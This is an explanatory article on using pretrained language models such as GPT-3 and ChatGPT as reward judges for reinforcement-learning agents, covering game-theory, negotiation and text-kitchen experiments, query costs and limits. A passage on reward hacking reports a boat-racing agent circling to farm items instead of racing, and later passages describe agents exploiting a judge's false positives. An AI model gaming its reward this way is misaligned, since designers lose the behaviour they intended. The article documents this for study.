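# Pretrained language models as zero-shot reward functions for reinforcement learning: method, cost and domain limits

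## Rewards, agents and asking a language model for a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards that measure how well it is doing, and changes its behaviour to get higher ones. Whatever produces the rewards is the reward function. In chess the rules supply one, since every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. For most tasks, someone has to write a formula or watch the agent and grade it. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a large language model instead. The model, already trained on text from the internet, is given the goal in ordinary words and a description of what the agent did. It is then asked whether the agent met the goal, and its answer becomes the reward.

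The method is attractive because a sentence or two of English replaces the reward formula or the human graders. But each query to a large model takes time and money, and training can take anywhere from a few hundred steps to several billion. The method also works only where the model can correctly identify what happened, because the agent learns whatever behavior the model scores highly. The early successes came from settings whose states are easy to write as text or symbols, so it is unclear how well the method works in other settings.

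Developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots, which is easy to confuse with the method described here. In this method, the language model stays fixed and helps to train something else, such as a game player or a robot controller. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorted 24 studies that combine reinforcement learning and language models and found four, including the one by Kwon and colleagues, in which a language model supplies or designs the reward.

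### The reinforcement-learning loop

Suppose an agent moves on a five-by-five grid with a key on one square, a locked door, and a goal square behind the door. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$, which consists of its position, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. It then chooses an action $a_t$, which can be moving in one of four directions, picking up the key, or opening the door. The environment returns a reward $r_{t+1}$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which training changes. An episode is one complete run, which here ends at the goal or after 100 steps. A trajectory is the record of the states and actions in an episode.

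Training does not chase the next reward alone. It tries to raise the return, the sum of all later rewards, in which distant ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If an agent reaches the goal with its tenth action, its return from the start is $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. If it needs twenty actions, its return is $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.14. The shorter route has the higher return, even though the reward function has no term for speed.

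A sparse reward is zero at almost every step and positive only when the agent completes the task. It is simple to specify but hard to learn from. In a small grid world with a key, a door and a goal, an untrained agent moving at random has to reach all three in that order before it receives any reward, and until then no action looks better than any other. A dense reward also gives the agent something for picking up the key and opening the door, so it can learn from partial progress. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tested this in such a grid world with a reward derived from a language model's preferences. The reward singled out picking up the key and opening the door as important steps, and the agent reached a high success rate in a fraction of the time steps that the sparse reward required.

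### Why rewards are hard to supply

A reward is easy to write for a grid, because the goal is a square. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor measures whether a table is clean. Social goals are even harder to specify, such as a user's wish for an agent that negotiates flexibly. An engineer might subtract a point each time the agent repeats an offer, but then an agent that makes ten different absurd offers gets a perfect score. The engineer can add a penalty for absurd offers, but then has to define "absurd" and decide how much that penalty should weigh against the one for repetition.

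Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. In a well-known case described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent in a boat-racing game received rewards for collecting items as well as for winning. It abandoned the race and circled a small area, collecting the same items over and over. Dense rewards make the problem worse because, as Yang and colleagues point out, each added component is one more thing for the agent to exploit.

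People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define, so the obvious alternative is to let them do the grading. Grading everything is out of the question when an agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. From the answers they trained a learned reward model, a small, fast network that imitates the human judgments and can score every step without further help. If $R(A)$ is the total that the network assigns to clip $A$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

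$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an option that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scoring network until these predictions fit the recorded choices. The same formula is used when a language model makes the comparisons.

The method needed little human feedback. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more uneven. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made reward formula, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so the experiments with human feedback required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

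Labelling comparisons for a single behaviour takes people little time, but they have to do it again for each new goal and each user with different wishes, and some tasks need far more labels. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how many comparisons preference-based training needed to equal their own method on four control and robot tasks. The number ranged from about 670, for a car climbing a hill, to about 13,500, for a robot arm reaching a target. At the pace of the 2017 graders, 13,500 comparisons would take 11 to 19 hours. People also can't do all the labelling in advance. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score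 them, and played endless rallies.

### Goal in words, behaviour in words, yes or no

A pretrained language model can stand in for the person. In this role it is the judge. Its prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the goal, an account of what the agent did, and a question. For the grid, the account might be "The agent picked up the key, opened the door and stopped one square short of the goal", and the question "Did the agent reach the goal?" The judge should answer "No", and a few lines of code turn "No" into 0 and "Yes" into 1. In symbols,

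$$r = g\big(\mathrm{LLM}(\text{task},\ \text{goal},\ f(\tau),\ \text{question})\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory or some part of it, $f$ turns it into text, and $g$ turns the answer into a number. The rest of the training algorithm stays as it was. A user who wants different behaviour edits the goal and trains again.

The judge works zero-shot if its prompt contains only a description of the goal, and few-shot if the prompt also contains a handful of labelled examples. It gets no further training in either case. Both approaches assume that the model already has enough knowledge of the task. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of how agents learn skills that span many steps, treats this as the starting assumption for all such methods and acknowledges that it may not always hold.

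Much of the work goes into designing $f$. A caption, meaning a text description of a state or event, is trivial to produce for the grid because a program can write out its discrete states exactly. The same is true of payoff tables and board positions, and such environments are called symbolic domains. The motion of a robot arm has no ready-made description, so somebody has to decide which movements to describe or give the judge images instead. Using images requires a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text.

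A yes-or-no answer is also coarse. An agent that stops one square short of the goal gets the same 0 as one that never left its starting square. Wrong answers do more damage, especially false positives, which reward behaviour that did not meet the goal. A judge that is right about 99 episodes in 100 can still ruin the training if its one error is a false positive that the agent can repeat at will, since the agent will then do little else. It therefore helps to measure labelling accuracy (how often the judge's reward matches the true one during training) separately from agent accuracy (how often the trained agent's behaviour meets the true objective).

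### Four ways to get rewards from a pretrained model

Asking for a score is one of several options. Klissarov and colleagues and *Discovering Temporal Structure* both distinguish four:

- Ask for the score directly. The judge reads a state or a trajectory and returns the reward, as a yes or no or as a number on a scale. This is the method that the cases here examine.
- Ask for preferences. The judge says which of two states or trajectories is better, and these preference labels train a learned reward model, just as human comparisons do. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), a vision-language model first describes and compares two images with the goal in mind, and a second prompt extracts the label from what it wrote.
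- Ask for reward code. The model writes a program that computes the reward, and the program then runs at every step at almost no cost. Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Code as Reward*, chose this route because frequent queries to a vision-language model would slow training down. The code needs variables to work with, such as positions and distances, so it suits "spin the pen" better than "negotiate flexibly".
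- Compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. One network encodes the goal, another encodes what the camera sees, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is close to 1 when they point the same way. The networks can be small (the main one that Koussios and colleagues used has 86 million parameters), but the rewards are often noisy.

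*CoRe* (2026), a method that uses feedback from vision-language models, still sorts competing methods into scores, code and preferences, and gives embedding similarity as its example of a score.

### When to ask the judge

Direct scoring still requires a major decision about how often to ask the language model for a score. Suppose the grid agent trains for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each, a million steps in all. It can stand on 25 squares, with or without the key, with the door open or shut, so it can meet at most 25 × 2 × 2 = 100 different states.

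| When the judge answers | Questions in the whole run |
|---|---|
| Once per possible outcome, with the answers stored | at most 100 |
| Once per episode | 10,000 |
| At every step | 1,000,000 |

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) gives a rough figure of 1 to 10 US cents per GPT-4 call. At that price, judging every episode would cost $100 to $1,000 in total, and judging every step would cost $10,000 to $100,000. Whatever the price per call, judging every step multiplies the cost by the number of steps in an episode.

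Storing the answers requires by far the fewest calls to the language model, and researchers can reuse them when they repeat a training run with different random seeds, as they usually do. However, this works poorly for a robot that looks up camera images, because two images are almost never identical and it would hardly ever find a match. Storage can also be impractical when the goal depends on how the agent reaches an outcome, as in a negotiation. The model then has to judge the whole trajectory, and with six actions and 100 steps there are more than $10^{77}$ possible sequences of actions. If a stored answer is wrong, the agent receives the same wrong reward every time it returns to that state.

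Asking once per episode works for goals of this kind, but the reward is sparse, with one number for 100 actions and no indication of which actions mattered. Asking at every step can give a dense reward, but only if the question also changes. The answer to "Did the agent reach the goal?" is "No" at nearly every step, so the question must instead be whether the latest event helps, which is harder to judge.

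Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, attribute the early successes of direct scoring partly to the small number of observations involved. Kwon and colleagues could query the language model directly because their tasks needed relatively few observations. When training takes billions of observations, querying the model about each one is computationally infeasible.

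## Two-player games and negotiation: the 2023 experiments of Kwon and colleagues

Kwon and colleagues, a team at Stanford University and DeepMind, tried direct scoring on three small tasks: two-player matrix games, the Ultimatum Game, and a negotiation over books, hats and balls. In nearly all of the experiments, they used GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, as the judge. They set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to 0. Only the matrix games tested zero-shot judging, since the prompts for the other two tasks contained one to ten examples.

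### From a finished episode to a reward

The negotiation shows the whole procedure. The agent, Alice, bargains with Bob, a fixed partner program, and the user wants Alice to be a "versatile" negotiator. The four parts of the prompt are:

- The task: Alice and Bob are deciding how to split some books, hats and balls.
- The objective. Here the user supplies a sample negotiation in which Alice makes two different proposals, with the verdict "Yes, because she suggested different proposals."
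- The episode: Alice asks for a book and a hat, Bob makes a counter-proposal, Alice asks for a book and a hat again, and they agree on a split worth five points to each.
- The question: "Is Alice a versatile negotiator?"

GPT-3 answers "No", because Alice made the same proposal twice, and the reward is 0.

For each task, the researchers wrote by hand both $f$, which produces the text, and $g$, which turns the answer into a 0 or a 1. The output of $f$ can describe the final state, the final action or the whole trajectory. In the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation, $g$ searches the answer for "Yes" or "No". In the rare cases when it found neither, the researchers skipped the episode in training and left it out of the accuracy figures.

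The agent then updates its policy and plays another episode. For the negotiation, Kwon and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. In its plainest form, with $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers inside the policy $\pi$, $\alpha$ for the step size and $r$ for the judge's verdict on the episode, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, r \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

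If the judge outputs "Yes", every action in the episode becomes somewhat more likely in the same situation. If it outputs "No", $r$ is 0 and the action probabilities don't change.

For every objective except those in a small user study, the researchers also wrote the true reward function as a formula. They used it to check GPT-3's judgments and the trained agent, and to train a comparison agent without GPT-3. This check works only for goals that a formula can capture. "Versatile", for instance, meant that Alice never makes the same proposal twice, which still allows a string of absurd offers. The experiments therefore show how well GPT-3 reproduced simple rules, but give less evidence about vaguer goals.

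### Four games, four ideas of a good outcome

In a matrix game, two players each choose one of two actions at the same moment, and a table gives the rewards for each of the four possible combinations. Kwon and colleagues used four games that appear in every textbook on the subject:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated.
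- In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each would like the other to swerve, and if neither does, both crash.
- In Stag Hunt, the players can hunt a stag together or settle for a smaller prize that each can get alone.
- In Battle of the Sexes, both want to do the same thing, but each prefers a different thing.

Kwon and colleagues combined each game with four objectives. Total welfare selects the outcomes with the largest sum of rewards. Equality selects those where both players receive the same reward. Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, selects those where the worse-off player receives as much as possible. Pareto-optimality selects every outcome where neither player's reward can rise without the other's falling.

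The prompt contained no examples and never named the game. It listed the four outcomes as options A to D, followed by a question about which of them satisfied the objective, the phrase "Let's think step by step", and the start of a definition, such as "An outcome is Pareto-optimal if". GPT-3 had to complete the definition and then apply it. The researchers developed the prompt on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four test games, by trying different wordings until one gave accurate answers. They then used the same structure for all four games.

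The agent's side of the experiment was very simple. It observed nothing and picked one of the four joint outcomes, so in effect it chose for both players, and no strategic contest took place. It learned with DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict the return from each action. In a game of one step there are no later rewards, so the network only has to learn four numbers. In simplified form, each time the agent tries outcome $a$ and receives reward $r$, its estimate moves a little towards $r$:

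$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(a)\big)$$

After 500 steps of training, the agent chooses the outcome with the highest estimate.

A baseline condition left out the objective and asked only which options the two players should select. The summary figures, averaged over games and objectives, are these:

| | GPT-3 with the objective | GPT-3 with no objective | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
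| Labelling accuracy | 0.61 | 0.19 | (not applicable) |
| Agent accuracy | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Without an objective in the prompt, GPT-3 did little better than chance. It often cited rewards that were not in the table, and its reasoning was incoherent. The 42-point gap in labelling accuracy probably overstates the objective's effect a little, because the published example of the baseline prompt also lacks the instruction to think step by step and the opening of a definition.

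The game of Chicken shows how a judge with a labelling accuracy of 0.61 could train agents that were right 88% of the time.

### Chicken, worked through

Kwon and colleagues gave Chicken the following rewards, with player 1's first. The last four columns show which outcomes satisfy each objective.

| Option | Rewards | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
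| A (both swerve) | (2, 2) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B (only player 1 swerves) | (1, 3) | yes | no | no | yes |
| C (only player 2 swerves) | (3, 1) | yes | no | no | yes |
| D (neither swerves) | (0, 0) | no | yes | no | no |

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome raises one player's reward without lowering the other's. Option A is Pareto-optimal because player 1 can get more than 2 only in C, which lowers player 2's reward from 2 to 1, and player 2 can get more than 2 only in B, which lowers player 1's reward from 2 to 1. B is also Pareto-optimal because player 2 already has the highest reward in the game, and any outcome that gives player 1 more than 1 gives player 2 less than 3. The same argument, with the players exchanged, covers C. Option D fails because every other option gives both players more. The correct answer is therefore A, B and C.

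Labelling accuracy in these games was a strict measure. An answer that included any wrong outcome scored 0. Otherwise the score was the share of the correct outcomes that the answer listed. If $L$ is the set of outcomes that the judge lists and $C$ the correct set,

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} |L| / |C| & \text{if } L \text{ contains only correct outcomes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

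Kwon and colleagues state the rule in words and somewhat loosely, but this reading reproduces their scores for random guessing. In Chicken, with Pareto-optimality as the objective, a judge that tosses a coin for each option leaves out D half the time. When it does, it lists half of the correct outcomes on average, so its average score is 25%. The average over all four games is 17%, which matches the published figure.

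Now suppose that the judge's list becomes the reward, 1 for every outcome on the list and 0 for the rest:

| Judge's list | Labelling score | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | one of A, B and C: correct |
| A | 1/3 | A: correct |
| A, D | 0 | A or D, whichever it happens to favour |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | any outcome, possibly D |
| D | 0 | D: wrong |

A judge that lists only A misses two of the three correct outcomes, but the agent can still learn to reach A because A is rewarded. A judge that lists A and D makes only one false positive, but the compromise and the crash now both earn 1. Which of them the agent learns to choose then depends on chance factors, such as the network's initial values or the outcome the agent tried first. Missed outcomes seriously harm training only when the judge misses all of them, because then every reward is 0 and the agent learns nothing.

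With GPT-3 as judge, agents reached 100% accuracy for total welfare and equality, and 75% for Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality, equivalent to failing in one game out of four. Part of the problem with Rawlsian fairness was that GPT-3 defined it as the least a player could get if the other player maximised their own reward, which is a different game-theory concept. In Chicken, that definition points towards B or C, where one player gets 3 and the other gets 1, instead of A. GPT-3 defined Pareto-optimality correctly but could still misapply it to a table with four rows, and the agents did no better there.

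### How much the 88% proves

Agent accuracy was also a lenient measure in these games, because many outcomes counted as correct. With the usual payoffs, 29 of the 64 combinations of game, objective and outcome satisfy the objective. An agent that picked at random would be right 45% of the time, so the baseline's 54% is close to chance, and 88% is closer to chance than it first appears.

The objectives also overlap. In Chicken, mutual cooperation (option A) satisfies all four, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. In Battle of the Sexes, an outcome in which the players coordinate satisfies every objective except equality. A judge that ignored the objective and always approved only the cooperative outcome, or only one of the coordinated outcomes in Battle of the Sexes, would train a correct agent in 15 of the 16 cases (94%), a higher rate than GPT-3's. Cobben, Huang and colleagues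 (2026) found the same overlap in *GT-HarmBench*, a set of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built on games of this kind. In every scenario outside Chicken, the same outcomes were best by total welfare, Rawlsian fairness and a third measure of welfare. In Chicken, mutual cooperation often tied on total welfare with an outcome in which one player gives way.

If GPT-3 had simply approved cooperation regardless of the question, the baseline would have scored much higher. The labelling figures are lower, but they are better evidence that GPT-3 interpreted the objectives correctly, because labelling requires identifying the whole set of correct outcomes.

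### Scrambled payoffs

GPT-3's training data very likely included discussions of these games, so the model might have been recalling answers instead of working them out. To check for a bias towards the usual order, Kwon and colleagues ran the games again with the rewards attached to different actions. In the scrambled version of Chicken, option A gives (3, 1), B gives (2, 2), C gives (1, 3) and D still gives (0, 0). The arithmetic is no harder, and the Pareto-optimal set is still A, B and C. But the only correct answer for Rawlsian fairness is now B, so a judge that gives the usual answer, A, scores 0.

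Scrambling lowered labelling accuracy for most of the objectives. GPT-3's advantage over the no-objective baseline was 48 percentage points in the regular order and 36 in the scrambled order. These average 42 points, which equals the gap between the summary labelling accuracies of 0.61 and 0.19, so the summary figures seem to pool both orders. The agent accuracies of 75% and 100% come from the regular order alone, which partly explains why they are so much higher than GPT-3's labelling accuracy.

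Kwon and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did worse after scrambling because it relied on memory. In its training texts, each joint action in a famous game usually comes with particular payoffs, and scrambling breaks that link, which makes the game unfamiliar. The researchers did not test this explanation further. A model that favored the first option listed would also do well in regular Chicken, where A is correct for every objective, and worse after scrambling. Scrambling changes both the link between actions and payoffs and the position of the correct answers, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

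Later work found both effects in newer models, though with the models as players instead of judges. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, reversed the payoffs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so that "defect" became the cooperative choice. When the prompt named the game, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo never chose "defect" in the first round under either set of payoffs. Some of their written reasoning cited tit-for-tat, a strategy that begins by cooperating. When the prompt called the actions X and Y and didn't mention prisons, the choices mostly followed the payoffs. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o chose Y 5% of the time under the normal payoffs and 100% of the time under the reversed ones.

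This makes the memory explanation plausible but does not settle it. The 2023 prompts called the moves "action1" and "action2" and did not name the game, much like the condition in which Ong's models did well. If GPT-3 recognised Chicken, it must have done so from the numbers and their arrangement. Ong's intermediate condition suggests that models can do something like this. Its prompt omitted the game's name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect", and GPT-4o worked out which game it was. The reversed payoffs favoured defection, but GPT-4o defected in only 35% of runs with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 70% without it.

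Cobben and colleagues tested the effect of position by shuffling the options in games where the players only need to make the same choice. Success fell by 10.5 percentage points on average across their models, but by only 3 to 6 points for advanced ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Smaller models can be much more sensitive to order. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions cut one model's rate of cooperation by 58 points. But of 71 comparisons in which only the presentation changed, just 8 showed a significant shift in behaviour.

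The work closest to the judge's role is *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), which compared models' estimates of a game's expected payoff with human judgments and the results of search programs. Ordinary language models gave better estimates when they wrote out their reasoning, but models trained to reason did substantially better still. GPT-3 is an ordinary language model. A current reasoning model would very probably score well above 0.61 on a four-row table, so that score reflects the limits of the 2023 judges more than those of the method.

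### The Ultimatum Game: one example and an explanation

Some goals have no standard name. For example, a person might accept an unequal split of money up to a point but be unable to say where that point is. Kwon and colleagues used the Ultimatum Game to test whether a few examples could convey such a preference. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject unfair offers to punish the proposer.

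The agent played the second player and learned to reject offers according to one of five preferences. Two depended on percentages (reject anything below 30%, or below 60%, of the total), and two on amounts (reject unfair offers below $10, or below $100). The fifth was to reject anything except an equal split. Every method got this one right, so it was too easy to be informative.

For the other preferences, the researchers compared GPT-3 with a small neural network trained on the same examples. Ten examples without explanations were enough for both. With a single example, the network's accuracy dropped, while GPT-3's stayed high if the example included a short explanation. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points and agent accuracy by about 29. Across all conditions, GPT-3 reached a labelling accuracy of 0.91 and an agent accuracy of 0.90, while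 the network reached 0.67 on both measures.

The explanation, however, included the threshold for rejecting an offer. In the published example, the proposer keeps $9.78 of $10 and offers $0.22. The explanation is that the second player should reject because $0.22 is less than $3, which is 30% of $10. The prompt never states the preference as a general rule, but GPT-3 did not have to infer it from one case. It had to compare each new offer with $3. The small network accepted only numbers as input and never received the explanation, so the two methods had different information. The result does show that a language model can use a reason as well as a label, and a person can write a reason with little effort.

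Stating the threshold may matter more when a preference is unusual. Bin Tareaf changed the Ultimatum Game so that a player who rejected an offer still received 40 points out of 100, which makes it right to reject anything below 40. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold there, and it was the only one with reasoning training. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, which puts its threshold near a third of the total, where people tend to put it in the ordinary game. These models were players, but a model acting as a judge could also fall back on the customary threshold if the prompt didn't state the intended one.

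The task description mattered little. When the researchers removed it, labelling accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with one example that included an explanation, and fell by about 4 with ten examples that had no explanations.

### Deal or No Deal: four negotiating styles

The negotiation task, Deal or No Deal, was the longest of the three, with up to 100 time steps per episode. Alice and Bob divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, and neither can earn more than 10 points. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. They negotiate through coded moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end) because agents trained to negotiate in free English tend to drift into gibberish. Alice first learned from records of human negotiations and then trained against Bob with the judge's rewards.

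There were four target styles, which GPT-3 had to pick up from three sample negotiations with explained verdicts:

| Style | True rule | Points, Alice minus Bob | Share of Alice's moves that were unique | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | never repeats a proposal | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | gets more points than Bob | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
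| Stubborn | keeps making the same proposal | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

The figures for the trained agents differ in the directions that labels such as "stubborn" suggest. The rewards also had side effects. The rule for "stubborn" does not require a deal, and in one sample negotiation the stubborn Alice repeated a demand until Bob walked away and both ended with nothing.

GPT-3's labelling accuracy was 0.90, against 0.50 for a neural network trained on the same three examples. The network needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3. Agents trained with GPT-3's labels as the reward reached an accuracy of 0.80, against 0.33 for those trained with the network's. Agents trained with the true reward did only slightly better, at 0.84, partly because more of Alice's negotiations ended in disagreement when she was trained for the competitive style. A disagreement counts as a failure because neither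 side comes out ahead.

The versatile style shows another way labelling accuracy can mislead. The network learned to answer "No" to 96% of negotiations. Because about 70% of the negotiations were not versatile, it appeared as accurate as GPT-3. But an agent learns from the "Yes" answers, and the network gave so few that it provided almost no reward. Agents trained with it performed much worse than those trained with GPT-3.

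The effect was stronger still when Kwon and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Labelling accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and agent accuracy fell by 49. GPT-2 still beat the small network by 24 points as a labeller, but it was slightly worse as a source of rewards. Labelling accuracy alone therefore does not predict how well the agent will perform. A modest loss of accuracy in the judge can prevent the agent from learning most of what it otherwise would, depending on which cases the judge mislabels. In Chicken, by contrast, a judge with a score of 1/3 trains a perfect agent.

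### Ten users and a change of wording

In the tests described so far, the researchers had written the true rules themselves. They also ran a pilot study with ten people who had their own ideas of a good negotiator. Each person picked one of the four styles or made up another. Four chose assertive styles such as stubborn or ambitious, four chose accommodating ones such as polite or considerate, and two chose versatile. None of them saw the researchers' definitions of the styles. Each participant looked through ten sample negotiations, picked three as examples, and for each wrote whether Alice had shown the chosen style and why.

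The researchers then trained two agents per person, one with these examples and one with every "Yes" and "No" reversed. Participants rated how well each agent matched their style on a scale from 1 to 5. The first kind averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56. With ten participants, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The comparison favored the first kind of agent, though, because the other had been trained to do the opposite. The study shows that a few examples from an untrained person can steer an agent, but not how much better the result is than an ordinary negotiator with no particular style.

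Users will also word their prompts differently, so the method needs to tolerate changes in wording. For the stubborn style, the original prompt gave a labelling accuracy of 0.97. Replacing the word "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" or the rare "froward" gave 0.91 on average, and using different sample negotiations gave 0.93. Changing or removing the explanations had the largest effect, lowering the average to 0.79. The explanations were also important in the Ultimatum Game. All of these accuracies were above the small network's 0.58.

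### Fifty answers for ten thousand steps

Because of what they call "limited resources", Kwon and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers for both one-step tasks in batches before training and stored them. Even for tasks this small, they did not query the model at every step.

| Task | Length of one training run | Questions to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | 500 steps | one per game and objective |
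| Ultimatum Game | 10,000 steps | 50 for each version of the prompt |
| Deal or No Deal | 250 starting situations, each used once | about 250, during training |

In the matrix games, one GPT-3 answer classified all four outcomes, so 16 prompts covered every combination of game and objective in the regular order. Training on those combinations with three random seeds took 24,000 steps in total. Unlike in the general method, the prompt contained no episode, because GPT-3 evaluated the possible outcomes in advance and a stored table supplied the reward once the agent had chosen. The researchers also had no working $g$ for these games. Zero-shot answers varied so much in form that they read each one and converted it by hand, which is easy for a few dozen answers but infeasible for thousands.

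In the Ultimatum Game, Kwon and colleagues could store the language model's judgments and reuse them as rewards because they had generated a fixed set of 50 splits beforehand. A sum of $10 can be divided in 1,001 ways to the cent, so splits would have repeated less often if the proposer had chosen freely. Over 10,000 steps, each stored judgment was used about 200 times on average, including the wrong ones.

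*The End of Reward Engineering* puts the time for a GPT-4 call at 1 to 10 seconds, whereas an ordinary reward function takes microseconds. Made one after another, 10,000 calls would take between 3 and 28 hours, and 50 would take less than ten minutes. Stored answers were no use in the negotiation, where trajectories seldom repeat, but the task was short enough for the calls to remain practical. Some later projects have also kept calling a language model during training for similarly small problems. In *FairMarket-RL* (2025), a language model scores the fairness of trades throughout training in a simulated market with two sellers and one buyer. Planned future work on that project includes replacing the model with a smaller, faster copy.

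### Limits

Kwon and colleagues named several limits of their work. The rewards were binary, so they suggested using the probability that the model assigns to each word of its answer as a finer score. Later work with shopping agents used scores between 0 and 1. The method also needed some prompt design, and it was unclear how much a new task would require. Because the judge could read only text, they proposed models that also accept images, which later researchers used as judges for robots. They also wanted a larger user study.

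The choice of tasks is a further limit. In all three, $f$ did little more than copy a few payoffs, amounts or coded moves into a sentence. The judge was given what had happened and only had to decide whether it met the goal. The researchers also knew in advance which facts the goal depended on, which they would not in a setting with many objects and no fixed list of goals.

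## A text-based kitchen: judging goals the agent sets itself

Kwon and colleagues knew every goal before training began, so they could word the judge's question in advance. This isn't possible when an agent makes up its own goals. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) built such an agent, LMA3, in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* ("autotelic" means setting one's own goals). Over 10,000 episodes it came up with about 9,000 differently worded goals, from "open the fridge" to "waste food". That was too many to write a reward function for each, so ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) served as the judge.

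### The kitchen

CookingWorld is a text game in which the program prints a description of the scene and the player answers with commands such as "slice orange bell pepper". In the usual version, described in *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (2022), the player follows a recipe and earns points for collecting the ingredients, cutting or cooking them as required, preparing the meal and eating it. LMA3 received neither these points nor a list of goals.

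Colas and colleagues put the agent in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. An episode lasts 25 steps. The game has 143 actions, of which about 30 to 50 are available at any moment, since the agent can't, for example, slice anything before picking up the knife. This was an easy version of the game. The hardest versions, according to *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020), scatter three ingredients over 12 locations. Observations and actions are already text, so turning a trajectory into a prompt only requires numbering the steps and copying them out.

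### One episode, three calls to ChatGPT

Before an episode, ChatGPT reads the previous trajectory and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has already reached. It proposes a new goal and splits it into two to four subgoals from the list. For example, it proposed rearranging a yellow apple and a yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard. The subgoals were to pick up the apple, take the potato, put the potato in the cupboard and put the apple there too.

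The agent stores a sequence of actions for every goal it has reached, so it now plays the four sequences in turn. With probability 0.2, it stops the last one at a random point. It fills the remaining steps with random actions, favouring those it has rarely tried. Suppose this time the episode ends with the potato in the cupboard, the apple still in hand and the dishwasher open.

A second prompt then shows ChatGPT the trajectory and asks for up to ten goals that the agent achieved, regardless of the original goal, and the step at which it achieved each. The answer might include "put a yellow ingredient in the kitchen cupboard" and "open the dishwasher". Treating a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another is called hindsight relabelling, and it dates from a 2017 algorithm, Hindsight Experience Replay. It was difficult to extend to goals expressed in words because something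 had to describe the states in sentences. Earlier attempts, listed in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023), trained a special model for each environment or relied on people to describe thousands of trajectories, whereas ChatGPT needed only a prompt.

The third prompt, for the judge, contains the trajectory and a list of the main goal, the subgoals and the new descriptions, so a single call can return as many as 15 verdicts. The judge checks the descriptions because ChatGPT may have hallucinated some of them. When it confirms one, the agent stores the actions from the start of the episode up to the step that completed it. If the agent already has a sequence for that goal, it keeps the shorter one.

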